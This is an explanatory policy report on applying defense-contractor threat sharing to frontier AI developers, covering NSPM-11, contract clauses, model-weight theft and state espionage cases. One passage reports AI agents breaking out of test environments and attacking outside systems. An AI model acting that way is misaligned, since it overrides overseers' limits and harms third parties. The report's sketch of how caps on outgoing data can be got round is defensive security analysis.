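# Does defense-contractor threat sharing fit frontier AI developers facing state attackers?

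## What is defense-contractor threat sharing, and why has it been proposed for AI developers?

Defense-contractor threat sharing is an arrangement between the United States government and the companies that design, make or service things for its military. These companies, including subcontractors, are called the defense industrial base, or DIB. The government tells them what it knows about hackers seeking military information, and they tell the government when hackers get in. A company whose contract involves sensitive military information must protect that information and report breaches. It can also join a voluntary sharing program and use free security services from the National Security Agency (NSA). The term "contractor model" covers both the duties and the help.

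On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump proposed extending some of the help to companies that build artificial intelligence. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" that would help secure America's most advanced AI. They were the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of NSA, working through the agency's AI Security Center.

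Under Trump's memorandum, the partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises (staged attacks to find weaknesses), help with vetting personnel, joint research on security problems that companies cannot tackle alone, better physical and cyber security for data centers, and "technical support similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". Only one paragraph of the memorandum covers the protection of AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an order to speed up national security agencies' adoption of AI.

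That paragraph is loose in ways that matter. Because the partnerships only "may" include the six items, an agency could meet the deadline with a few joint exercises and no intelligence at all. Read strictly, the comparison with defense contractors applies to technical support alone; threat intelligence and vetting stand beside it as separate items. The help depends on Congress having provided the money, and a closing provision rules out any enforceable right, so a developer that asks for help and hears nothing back has no claim. Nor does the developer owe anything in return. Section 4(c) contains no security standard and no duty to report a breach, and those are the things a defense contractor signs up to. (A different section, on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, may weigh on developers that sell to the government.)

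### What an attacker could take from an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their most obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The weights are stored in files, and a thief who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware and software without paying to train it. Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods, code and know-how that make training cheaper or the resulting model better. Some of this is in code repositories, and much of it is in researchers' heads.

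A rival can also copy a model's capabilities without breaking in to steal its weights. In distillation, a company sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Government Executive (2026) singled out distillation in its account of the memorandum and noted that the White House had accused China in April of "industrial-scale" distillation. Trump named malicious distillation attacks in section 4(c) as one of the threats the partnerships should help prevent.

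To rate protection against weight theft, people in the field often use a scale from RAND, an American research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five Security Levels by the kind of attacker a developer's protection can probably stop.

| Security Level | Attackers that the protection can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
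| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in the world, in their top-priority operations |

An insider here is a person with authorized access who takes, leaks or sabotages what they can reach, willingly or under pressure. State attackers are intelligence services, military units or contractors working for a government, and companies acting with its support. They belong mainly to the top two rows, but a government can also hire hackers of fairly ordinary skill, whom a developer at SL3 might well keep out.

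### Why the defense industry served as the template

Defense-contractor threat sharing has been proposed for AI developers partly because the NSA office that Trump told to approach AI companies, the AI Security Center, was already part of the office that works with defense contractors. When NSA set up the center in 2023, the Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) reported that it would sit inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private industry to protect the defense industrial base from adversaries led by China and Russia.

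Another argument for threat sharing is that the government may recognize a hacking group's servers or tools before a particular company encounters them. A company sees the attacks on its own network, while NSA collects intelligence abroad and the government hears from many victims. Officials can then share threat indicators, which are observable traces of an attacker that others can search for, such as a domain name, a network address, the fingerprint of a malicious file or a pattern of behavior. This helps only to the extent that attackers reuse their servers and tools. If a hacking group builds new ones for each victim, a trace from one victim does little to help the next.

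### What agencies have announced since June

The most visible change came in September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14434 and reports that the new term covers the same technologies and leaves security and acquisition rules unchanged. The wording invites confusion because AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* points out.

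NSA's AI Security Center has accordingly become the Super Intelligence Security Center, still inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. As of 19 November 2026, NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* gave the center's purpose as promoting the secure development and adoption of the technology within national security systems and the defense industrial base. That statement doesn't mention commercial AI developers. Elsewhere on the page, NSA refers to defending the nation's systems together with industry and lists the theft of models and training data among the dangers, but it names no partnership under section 4(c).

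That silence is weak evidence. Trump asked for partnerships but not for a public report on them, a classified annex to the memorandum was due in early September, and companies may prefer not to advertise that an intelligence agency is helping them. Still, no agency appears to have named a developer that has taken up the offer. The October deadline also came at an awkward time for NSA. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) relayed reports that the agency would begin a sweeping reorganization that month, with a new mission center for AI and full operation only in January 2027.

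Officials have announced measures related to, but distinct from, those in section 4(c). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that NSA had taken a key role in a voluntary government program for testing AI models, and that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies took part. Testing helps the government learn what a model can do, but it doesn't make the model harder to steal. In the autumn Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with a 120-day term and duties that include reviewing how AI companies report breaches.

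Members of the force met on 12 November. As CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead and the group's vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. This is the closest any of the announcements comes to a contractor-style exchange. The pressure behind it, however, came from a run of cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, so the standards may end up serving a purpose other than keeping foreign spies out. (A separate proposal, for an information-sharing center for the AI sector, is older than the memorandum.)

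Information has already moved the other way, from developers to NSA. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December the agency told operators of national security systems to strengthen their encryption after discoveries by frontier AI companies. The discoveries concerned weaknesses in encryption that everyone uses and had little to do with attacks on the companies, but they suggest that developers will talk to the agency when they have a reason to.

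### What a defense contract obliges a company to do

Threat sharing by defense contractors depends largely on one legal category, covered defense information. eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities*, the online text of 32 CFR Part 236, defines it as unclassified information whose handling is restricted by a law, regulation or government-wide policy, either because it is technical information with a military or space application or because it falls into another category in the government's registry of controlled unclassified information. The information must also be tied to a contract, meaning that either the Pentagon supplied it and marked or identified it in the agreement, or the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it in support of the work. A drawing of a missile part made to order would normally qualify. A company's own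 trade secrets would not unless they became part of the contract work, which makes the category difficult to apply to AI weights.

Contractors that handle covered defense information have duties under a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires them to provide "adequate security", defined as protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. In practice, that means meeting the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarizes a deviation under which the Pentagon holds contractors to Revision 2 of those requirements, rather than whichever version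 is current.

The Pentagon reorganized its purchasing rules in 2026 but did not change this clause, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. The surrounding rules are now in a new Part 240, set out in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*. Under Part 240, contracting officers include the clause in all contracts, including those for commercial products and services, except contracts that buy only commercial off-the-shelf items. That exception could matter a lot to a company that sells the Pentagon the same product it sells to everyone else.

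A second scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), checks whether contractors do what they have promised. It has three levels. At Level 1, a company assesses itself every year. At Level 2, it either assesses itself or pays a certified outside assessor, and at Level 3, a government team assesses it. Level 2 and 3 results last three years, with a yearly affirmation in between. When a contract specifies a level, the contracting officer may award it only to a company with a current status at that level or higher.

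The Pentagon has put third-party assessments of contractors' cybersecurity on hold. They were to expand from 10 November 2026, in Phase 2 of the certification program, but the department suspended that phase on 13 July and kept the self-assessments, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that on 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had proposed short- and medium-term repairs, but the pause was still in place in mid-November. Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements, but for now they mostly attest to their own compliance.

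### The sharing program and NSA's free services

The voluntary DIB Cybersecurity Program, also under Part 236, runs alongside these duties. Like the duties, it covers contractors and subcontractors that own or operate an unclassified system holding covered defense information. To join, a company must sign a standard Framework Agreement with the government. Before 2024 it also needed a Secret-level facility clearance, which is government approval for a company to hold classified material. The Department of Defense (2024) dropped that condition. Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Expands Contractor Cybersecurity Information Sharing Program* (2024) attributes the change partly to more companies wanting to join.

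Classified warnings still go only to cleared firms. To receive them electronically, a participant needs a Secret clearance, approved storage for Secret material, an account for handling encryption equipment and access to the Pentagon's secure communications. The Defense Cyber Crime Center, a Pentagon body for digital forensics, runs the exchange day to day through a unit called DCISE. Either side can leave at any time. Membership depends on remaining a defense contractor, and a company that stops being one must return or destroy the government's information if the government tells it to.

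NSA applies a wider test to its own services. They cost nothing and are open to any company that has a contract with the department or access to its non-public information. The agency listed four in April 2026:

- Protective DNS. Computers look up a domain name before they connect to it, and this service blocks the connection when the domain is a known malicious one.
- Attack surface management, which shows a company its internet-facing equipment as an attacker would see it.
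- Threat intelligence collaboration, in which NSA shares what it knows about adversaries.
- Continuous autonomous penetration testing, in which software attacks the company's internal network and reports the weak points along with advice on fixing them.

A firm with a Pentagon contract but no covered defense information could therefore use NSA's services yet be ineligible for the sharing program. An AI company that sells ordinary commercial access to its models could plausibly be in this position.

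### How one warning travels

Suppose a small maker of aircraft parts discovers that a strange program on an engineer's computer has been sending drawings, which are covered defense information, to an unfamiliar domain. Under the rule in eCFR, the company must first work out which computers, servers, data and user accounts the intruder reached, and whether the intruder got into other parts of the network. It has 72 hours from discovery to report to the Pentagon through an online portal. A subcontractor also reports directly to the Pentagon, and gives the report number to the company that hired it.

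The company then sends the malicious program to the Defense Cyber Crime Center for forensic analysis. It also keeps copies of the affected systems and the captured network traffic for at least 90 days, in case the Pentagon asks for them. Analysts can now extract the useful traces, in this case the domain and the file's fingerprint.

Before sharing these traces further, the government has to protect whatever would identify the victim or expose its trade secrets. The rule gives contractors a limited say in how far the Pentagon may share threat information obtained from them. The incident report counts as information created for the Pentagon, which may use it for any lawful government purpose, subject to the usual legal restrictions. The Pentagon can also share information that wasn't created for it with law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators, with organizations the threat may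 affect, and, once the victim's identity is removed, with the other firms in the program.

Those firms receive the domain and the fingerprint from the government through unclassified or classified channels. A security team at a radar manufacturer, for example, searches its logs for the domain. If it finds a match, it has an intruder to deal with, and otherwise it can block the domain. Participants have no obligation to use what they receive. Unless the government agrees otherwise, a participant can use the information only on systems based in the United States and share it only with colleagues who are US citizens and need to know. An outside security firm can see it once the government has approved that firm in writing, but nobody may build it into a product for sale.

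The 72-hour clock starts when the victim notices the break-in, by which time an intruder may have been inside for months, so the radar manufacturer's quick warning could be about an old intrusion. The system also depends on the first company being willing to report the break-in, and the Pentagon has tried to make that easier. Under Part 240, a reported incident is not by itself evidence of poor security, and a contracting officer must consult the department's cyber specialists before judging the company's compliance. Reporting does not excuse the security failings behind an incident. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) describes a settlement of 3 November in which two affiliated firms, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they had claimed payment while falling short of their contracts' security requirements. The case began with a whistleblower,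 and the Justice Department calls it its largest cybersecurity settlement of the kind.

### What the record shows

The latest official figures cover what the model costs and what contractors think of it. Part 236 does not require anyone to count the intrusions that shared warnings have stopped, which is the number an AI developer would most want to see. When the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its certification scheme, it cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. Its review drew more than 1,100 written responses, and MeriTalk reports that over half favored pausing and reforming the scheme. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, concluded from the review that "Compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment records the state of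 a company on one day. Small contractors told a House subcommittee on 18 November that the problems begin before assessment, with how the government labels information. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said in testimony quoted in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* that contractors cannot be expected to protect information properly when the government has not clearly identified what needs protecting.

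## How do model weights and algorithmic secrets differ from the information contractors protect?

When an aircraft-parts maker's drawings leak, it loses control of something the Pentagon ordered, has a legal interest in and should have marked as sensitive. An AI developer's main assets, its model weights and algorithmic secrets, came about differently. The weights are a huge file that has to stay online to earn money, while many of the secrets would fit on a whiteboard. The table compares both with an aircraft drawing made to order, an ordinary example of covered defense information.

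| | Aircraft drawing made to order | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Contractor or government, with the government usually holding rights to use it | Developer | Developer, though staff carry much of it in their heads |
| Who marks it as sensitive | A government agency | The developer, if anyone | The developer, if anyone |
| Where it sits | Networks of the contractor and its suppliers | AI servers, many of them in rented data centers | Code repositories, documents, chat messages, memories |
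| Who or what needs it | Engineers and machinists on the job | Many machines, few people | Many researchers and engineers |
| What a thief still needs | A factory, materials, skilled workers | Servers with AI chips | Training servers, data, a capable research team |
| Whether the owner can repair the loss | Partly, by redesigning the part | No, though newer models reduce its value | No, though rivals may find the method anyway |

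### What a thief can do with each asset

Nevo and colleagues concentrated on weights in the RAND (2024) report that set out the Security Levels, because weights are the product of all the spending on training. They cite estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Rebuilding a model means paying for the computing, gathering the data and working out the methods, whereas someone who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The researchers put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

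Running a stolen model requires only computers, but it can require a lot of them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs a terabyte of fast memory just to hold its weights. That takes a server full of AI chips, which a government or large company can get but a lone hacker probably can't without renting.

The drawing of an aircraft part is much less useful by itself. To make the part, a thief needs the right alloy, the machine tools and people who know the techniques that aren't on the drawing, and then has to test the result. But an air force looking for weaknesses in an enemy's aircraft can learn from the drawing without making the part.

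Algorithmic secrets are the easiest of the three to carry, but in one respect they are harder to use than weights, because the thief must be able to train models. A method for training models cheaply is very valuable to a company that already has the chips and staff, since it can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights are a copy of one model as it was when taken. A government might therefore prefer the methods if it wants to help its own AI industry, and the weights if it wants a capable hacking tool soon.

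These losses are all hard to undo. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't recall a copied file or make a competitor forget what it has learned. RAND's team counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. Stolen weights lose their value faster than stolen aircraft designs, because an aircraft can stay in service for decades with the same parts, while a model that was the best available may look ordinary a year later. A warning that arrives months after a theft therefore misses much of the period when the stolen weights can do the most harm.

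### Whether a Pentagon contract covers the weights

If a developer trains a model to sell to businesses and the Pentagon then buys access to it, the developer becomes a defense contractor, but the model's weights are probably still not covered defense information.

The Pentagon's definition draws on a broader government-wide category, controlled unclassified information. eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) excludes from that category information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from a federal agency or was created or held for one. Weights that a developer trained at its own expense for commercial customers meet neither condition, so they fall outside the category. The Government Contractor (2024), a legal journal, recommends approaching the definition through exclusions like this one because the definition is so broad.

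*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the standard contract clause, applies only to information in a controlled category, and a company's wish to keep something secret doesn't create such a category. Within those categories, the clause extends to information that a contractor has "used, or stored" in support of the contract. Read alone, those words would cover the weights, because the developer uses them every time a Pentagon employee asks the model something. The questions that Pentagon staff type in, and the answers they get, are much likelier than the weights to fall in a controlled category.

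Weights adjusted for the military are a harder case. If the Pentagon pays a developer to train an existing model further on military data, the developer has created the new weights for an agency, and they could well be covered if they also fall into a controlled category. Yet nearly everything the new model can do may still come from the commercial one. The National Law Review lists the ownership of such fine-tuned weights among the open questions in defense contracting, and describes the Pentagon's clauses on data rights as "not designed for AI". The safeguarding clause takes its definitions of technical data and computer software from one of those clauses, and neither gives much guidance on whether model weights count as software.

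If the weights fall outside the category, the duties attached to it do not cover them. Contractors must report an incident within 72 hours only if it affects a system that holds covered defense information, the information itself, or their ability to provide support that the contract designates as critical, such as airlift or logistics. A theft of weights from the servers that handle commercial customers would ordinarily affect none of these. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026), in its July revision, similarly requires certification only for systems that handle controlled information or other non-public information produced or supplied under a federal contract. A developer could therefore put its Pentagon work on a small separate network, get that network certified and never show an assessor the machines that hold its weights.

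A developer would have good reasons to keep contract data and model weights on separate systems. If both were on one system, an intruder who went only for the weights could still trigger a report, because the incident would affect a covered system. Separating them is also cheaper and simpler, and it protects the Pentagon's data. But it leaves the company's most valuable asset outside the reporting requirement.

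This applies even more to developers that publish their weights. Anyone can download those weights, so there is no secret copy to steal, and the definition of controlled technical information excludes information that is lawfully public without restrictions. These developers may still have training methods worth stealing.

Congress has acted as though existing rules leave a gap. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, was enacted in December 2025 and orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. It explicitly covers weights, source code, training data, and the methods and algorithms behind a system. Companies that store or host such a system for the Pentagon would also have to follow the framework, and its strictest requirements are supposed to give protection similar to that of national security systems. ARI, an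 advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, says it closes "a dangerous gap" and mentions model theft among the threats. ARI has an interest in saying so, but the law's wording also suggests a gap.

The framework has no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the Pentagon owed Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, and that its certification scheme for contractors took years to come into effect after Congress first legislated on it. No framework appears to have been published yet. Even a finished one would start from systems the Pentagon has acquired, which leaves out models that a developer has trained but not yet sold. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on AI company security, argues that the most capable and dangerous models are probably those used only inside the developer.

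Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 that would widen reporting requirements. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company that supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon to report the theft of weights, or credible evidence of an attempt, within 72 hours. The duty would extend to any model the company had developed or hosted, whether or not the Pentagon used it. It would also cover attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain intellectual property related to a model, which would include many algorithmic secrets. As introduced, the bill is only a proposal, but she would hardly have needed to write it if the present clause clearly required such reports.

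### How long each asset takes to copy

The sizes of these assets matter as much as their legal status. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte. An intruder would need about 2.2 hours to send that out at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The table's sizes for the smaller items are rough assumptions, such as ten pages of plain text for the note.

| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
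|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-page note on a training method | 30 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | About a quarter of a second |
| A body of training code | 100 megabytes | Under a second | About 13 minutes |
| Weights with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | About 2.2 hours | About 93 days |

A developer can use this difference in size by limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. An intruder then has to stay undetected for as long as the copying takes, which gives the security team weeks instead of an afternoon to spot a steady outward flow. The limit does very little to protect code, and nothing to protect a short note describing an algorithmic secret, which could be sent out before anyone noticed.

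The 93 days depend on a few conditions. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model can compress the weights first, and storing them at 4 bits each instead of 8 halves the time to about 46 days. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic from all servers. If a developer caps each of a thousand servers at 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls all of them can send a different thousandth of the file from each and again take the whole model in 2.2 hours. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized one.

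For these reasons, RAND's researchers treated such limits as one part of a broader defense. They urged developers to keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to let fewer people access them. Most employees who use a model don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that runs the model but makes copying the weights difficult. The researchers included physical bandwidth limits among their longer-term measures for protecting against the most capable attackers.

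Anthropic has given the clearest public account of using such limits. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the company described bandwidth controls on outgoing data in its Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic enforces them in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. This matters because an attacker who takes over the network's controls may be able to raise a limit that exists as a setting, but can't make a slow cable carry more than it was built to. The essay finds "some evidence" that OpenAI is taking similar steps, with less detail in public. Overall, it puts the leading developers at about SL3, below the level meant to stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. The evidence comes largely from the companies' own descriptions of their defenses, and no outsider has published a test of the limits against a determined intruder.

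Methods need other protection, mostly controls on who learns what, which are difficult to apply in a research company. RAND's team points out that an architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it than need to touch the weights, including researchers improving the model and engineers making it run faster. Departing staff can take what they know to their next employer. RAND's study did not cover the protection of architecture, training data and source code, so a developer's Security Level rates how well it guards its weights, and outsiders can learn little from it about how well it guards its methods. As a modest first step, *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that developers extend their inventories of internal models to cover proprietary algorithms and training data, then decide which of them need extra security.

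### Why the weights have to sit on many servers

A contractor can keep a drawing locked in a secure room with only some inconvenience, but a developer that locked its weights away would have no product. AI chips produce an answer by repeatedly combining the customer's text with the weights, and they can do this fast enough only if the weights are already in memory on or close to the chips. Each loaded copy can handle only so many conversations at once. If a copy could handle 200, a million simultaneous conversations would take 5,000 copies. The developer also wants copies in several places, so that a power cut in one doesn't take down the whole service.

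Many of those copies sit in other companies' data centers, because few developers own enough chips to serve all their customers. A cloud provider may also sell the model to its own clients under an agreement with the developer. Either way, the developer depends on the provider's buildings, equipment and administrators. An intruder seeking the weights can target the provider instead, and the developer's security team may never see the logs that would reveal the intrusion.

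A developer can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, but the chips need the unencrypted numbers to run the model. RAND's researchers recommend confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. They also conceded that in 2024 it was not feasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. The technology has improved since then, but customers still expect constant online access.

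Contractors also put covered defense information in the cloud, under specific contract rules. The *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* clause requires a contractor that uses an outside cloud provider to ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the "Moderate" baseline of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The provider must also agree to report incidents, hand over malicious software and preserve evidence. No such rules cover commercial weights, so a developer has only the protections it negotiates with its provider.

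The largest American cloud companies sell to the Pentagon and can therefore qualify for threat warnings as defense contractors, while the AI developer renting their servers may not. The program's restrictions on passing warnings outside the company could then stop a provider from telling the developer what to look for. The provider can often act on a warning itself, by blocking an address or shutting out an intruder. But it can't easily judge whether a large transfer of data from the developer's servers is a theft or a routine update, because only the developer knows which transfers are normal.

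### The compact secrets that contractors already hold

The contrast with the defense industry is limited, because contractors also protect source code. The clause lists it as technical information, along with engineering drawings, data sets, manuals and process sheets. The code that guides a missile may be no larger than the code that trains a model, and could be stolen just as quickly under a limit on outgoing data. An adversary could then use the code and a simulator, without a factory, to look for ways to make the missile miss.

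Defense contractors have long faced the problem that algorithmic secrets pose. They mark sensitive documents, restrict who may open them and record who does. Developers could copy most of these practices without anyone's permission. Marking would be harder for them, and not only because researchers dislike it. The military orders a missile's guidance code, so an agency can decide that the code is sensitive and attach legal consequences to mishandling it. A training trick, however, may begin as one researcher's experiment and prove valuable only months later, after half the company has discussed it.

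## Do the states that attack AI developers resemble those that attacked defense firms?

The contractor model developed in response to governments that spent years breaking into one supplier after another to get American weapons designs. Prosecutors and security companies have documented many of those break-ins in detail. The record for AI developers is much thinner and comes mostly from press leaks, company statements and anonymous interviews, so any comparison depends on the quality of the evidence on each side.

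### Four campaigns against defense firms

In 2013 *APT1*, a report by the American security company Mandiant, traced a hacking group to a unit of the Chinese army. A year later US prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, with helping hackers in China steal aircraft data. In February 2022 the FBI, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of a Russian campaign against contractors cleared to handle classified material. In September 2025 Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, used the name RedNovember for a group it believes works for the Chinese state.

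| Campaign | Sponsor | Way in | Time undetected | What the hackers took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1, 2006–2013 | Chinese army, Unit 61398 | Phishing emails | 356 days on average, and 4 years 10 months at the longest | Hundreds of terabytes from at least 141 organizations in 20 industries |
| Su Bin's group, 2008–2014 | Chinese air force | Phishing emails | About a year on the main job, by the hackers' own account | Some 630,000 files on the C-17 transport plane, by the same account, and data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters |
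| Russian campaign, 2020–2022 | Russian state | Phishing, password guessing, known software flaws | At least six months in several networks | Emails and documents, including export-controlled technology |
| RedNovember, 2024–2025 | Chinese state, probably | Flaws in internet-facing equipment such as VPN gateways | Not published | Not published, though the group probably breached at least two US contractors |

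Su's case has the firmest evidence, because he pleaded guilty in 2016. In 2014, a US grand jury supported part of Mandiant's account by indicting five officers of Unit 61398 over thefts from American companies, though none of them has stood trial. The three agencies that blamed Russia published the hackers' methods but little of the evidence for who they were. The public attribution of RedNovember rests on one company's judgment.

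Threat sharing works best against attackers like APT1. Its hackers emailed employees a zip file containing a malicious program disguised as a PDF, then controlled the infected computers through servers that they also used against other victims. Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with its report, but the group went quiet and then returned with new servers, which made much of the list obsolete.

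Su's group was more selective. Su knew the aviation industry, so he told the hackers which people and companies to target and which of the files they found were worth taking. He also translated stolen material and hoped to sell it for profit. The conspiracy therefore served both a military and a private business, a combination that comes up again with AI.

### What is public about attacks on AI developers

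The best-known theft from a frontier developer happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) describes how the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology, which are algorithmic secrets in this report's terms, from forum posts. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

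OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The New York Times reported it in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. Fortune (2024) reported that the company believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government and did not alert the FBI. On the available evidence, this was not a state attack, but that was the company's own judgment, and investigators who might have known more had no chance to check it.

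Later writers have sometimes overstated the incident. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions it alongside FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting AI firms, and says that OpenAI "has reported breaches" of its systems. The press accounts describe one breach, which OpenAI had not reported publicly.

In the clearest case of an apparent foreign espionage group targeting an AI developer, the attack failed. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how, in May of that year, an outside source told the company that a suspected China-based group was sending malicious emails to its employees. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening the file inside would have displayed a document listing error messages while a program installed in the background and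 gave the hackers control of the computer.

OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its existing defenses had kept the emails out of their corporate mailboxes. The hackers had also written to personal accounts, and this finding doesn't show what happened there. "China-based" also doesn't mean that the Chinese government ordered the attack. Still, OpenAI named the group, described the malware and printed an image of one of the emails supplied by Proofpoint, an email security firm. No other case involving an AI developer is documented in that much detail.

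The most serious allegation, and the hardest to check, comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government. They spent a year interviewing officials, data-center operators and people inside AI companies. They told TIME they had learned of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property. They had also heard of an attack on a component of a similar data center that, if successful, would have shut the whole site for months. The brothers did not publicly name the companies or the attackers, and it is unclear whether a state was involved or whether the stolen property included model weights.

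In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) call all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and say insiders told them that states regularly steal leading model weights. They had unusual access, with more than 100 interviews, and withheld many details for security reasons. But the public version gives no date, victim or method for any theft of weights. One item they offer is a researcher's account of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. The joke is evidence of how staff felt about security, but weak evidence of who was in the network.

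Other writers have built on these claims without adding cases. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) describes Chinese espionage against AI labs as an "active siege". It cites the Gladstone report, general FBI warnings about Chinese theft, and the prosecution of a Google employee, which is an insider case. The argument from motive and ability is reasonable, but it provides no independent evidence of a break-in.

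By early December 2026, no government appeared to have publicly blamed a state for breaking into a frontier developer's network. The closest official accusation was in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). The agencies said that several Chinese companies had used distillation to copy American models' abilities, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They were not describing a break-in, and a government can be aware of such a campaign without running it.

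In June CrowdStrike (2026) said that China-linked groups were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology firms in its latest annual count. In the same press release it put North Korea's share of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions" at 47%. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they must measure different things. CrowdStrike did not name the victims, as HuffPost Greece's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερς συνιστούν τη μεγαλύτερη απειλή κατασκοπείας για τις εταιρείες τεχνολογίας* noted, and it counted chipmakers, consultancies and IT service companies along with software firms. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the findings. CrowdStrike's figures make attacks on AI developers more likely than not, but the company did not document one.

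Google's head of threat intelligence gave Congress a calmer account the same month. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) called frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said that attackers were targeting the software around them, such as open-source libraries and the connectors that link models to other programs. Google develops frontier models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Her claim of resilience also covers only the models, not other intrusions such as reading a researcher's messages.

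### Attacks on a developer and misuse of its models

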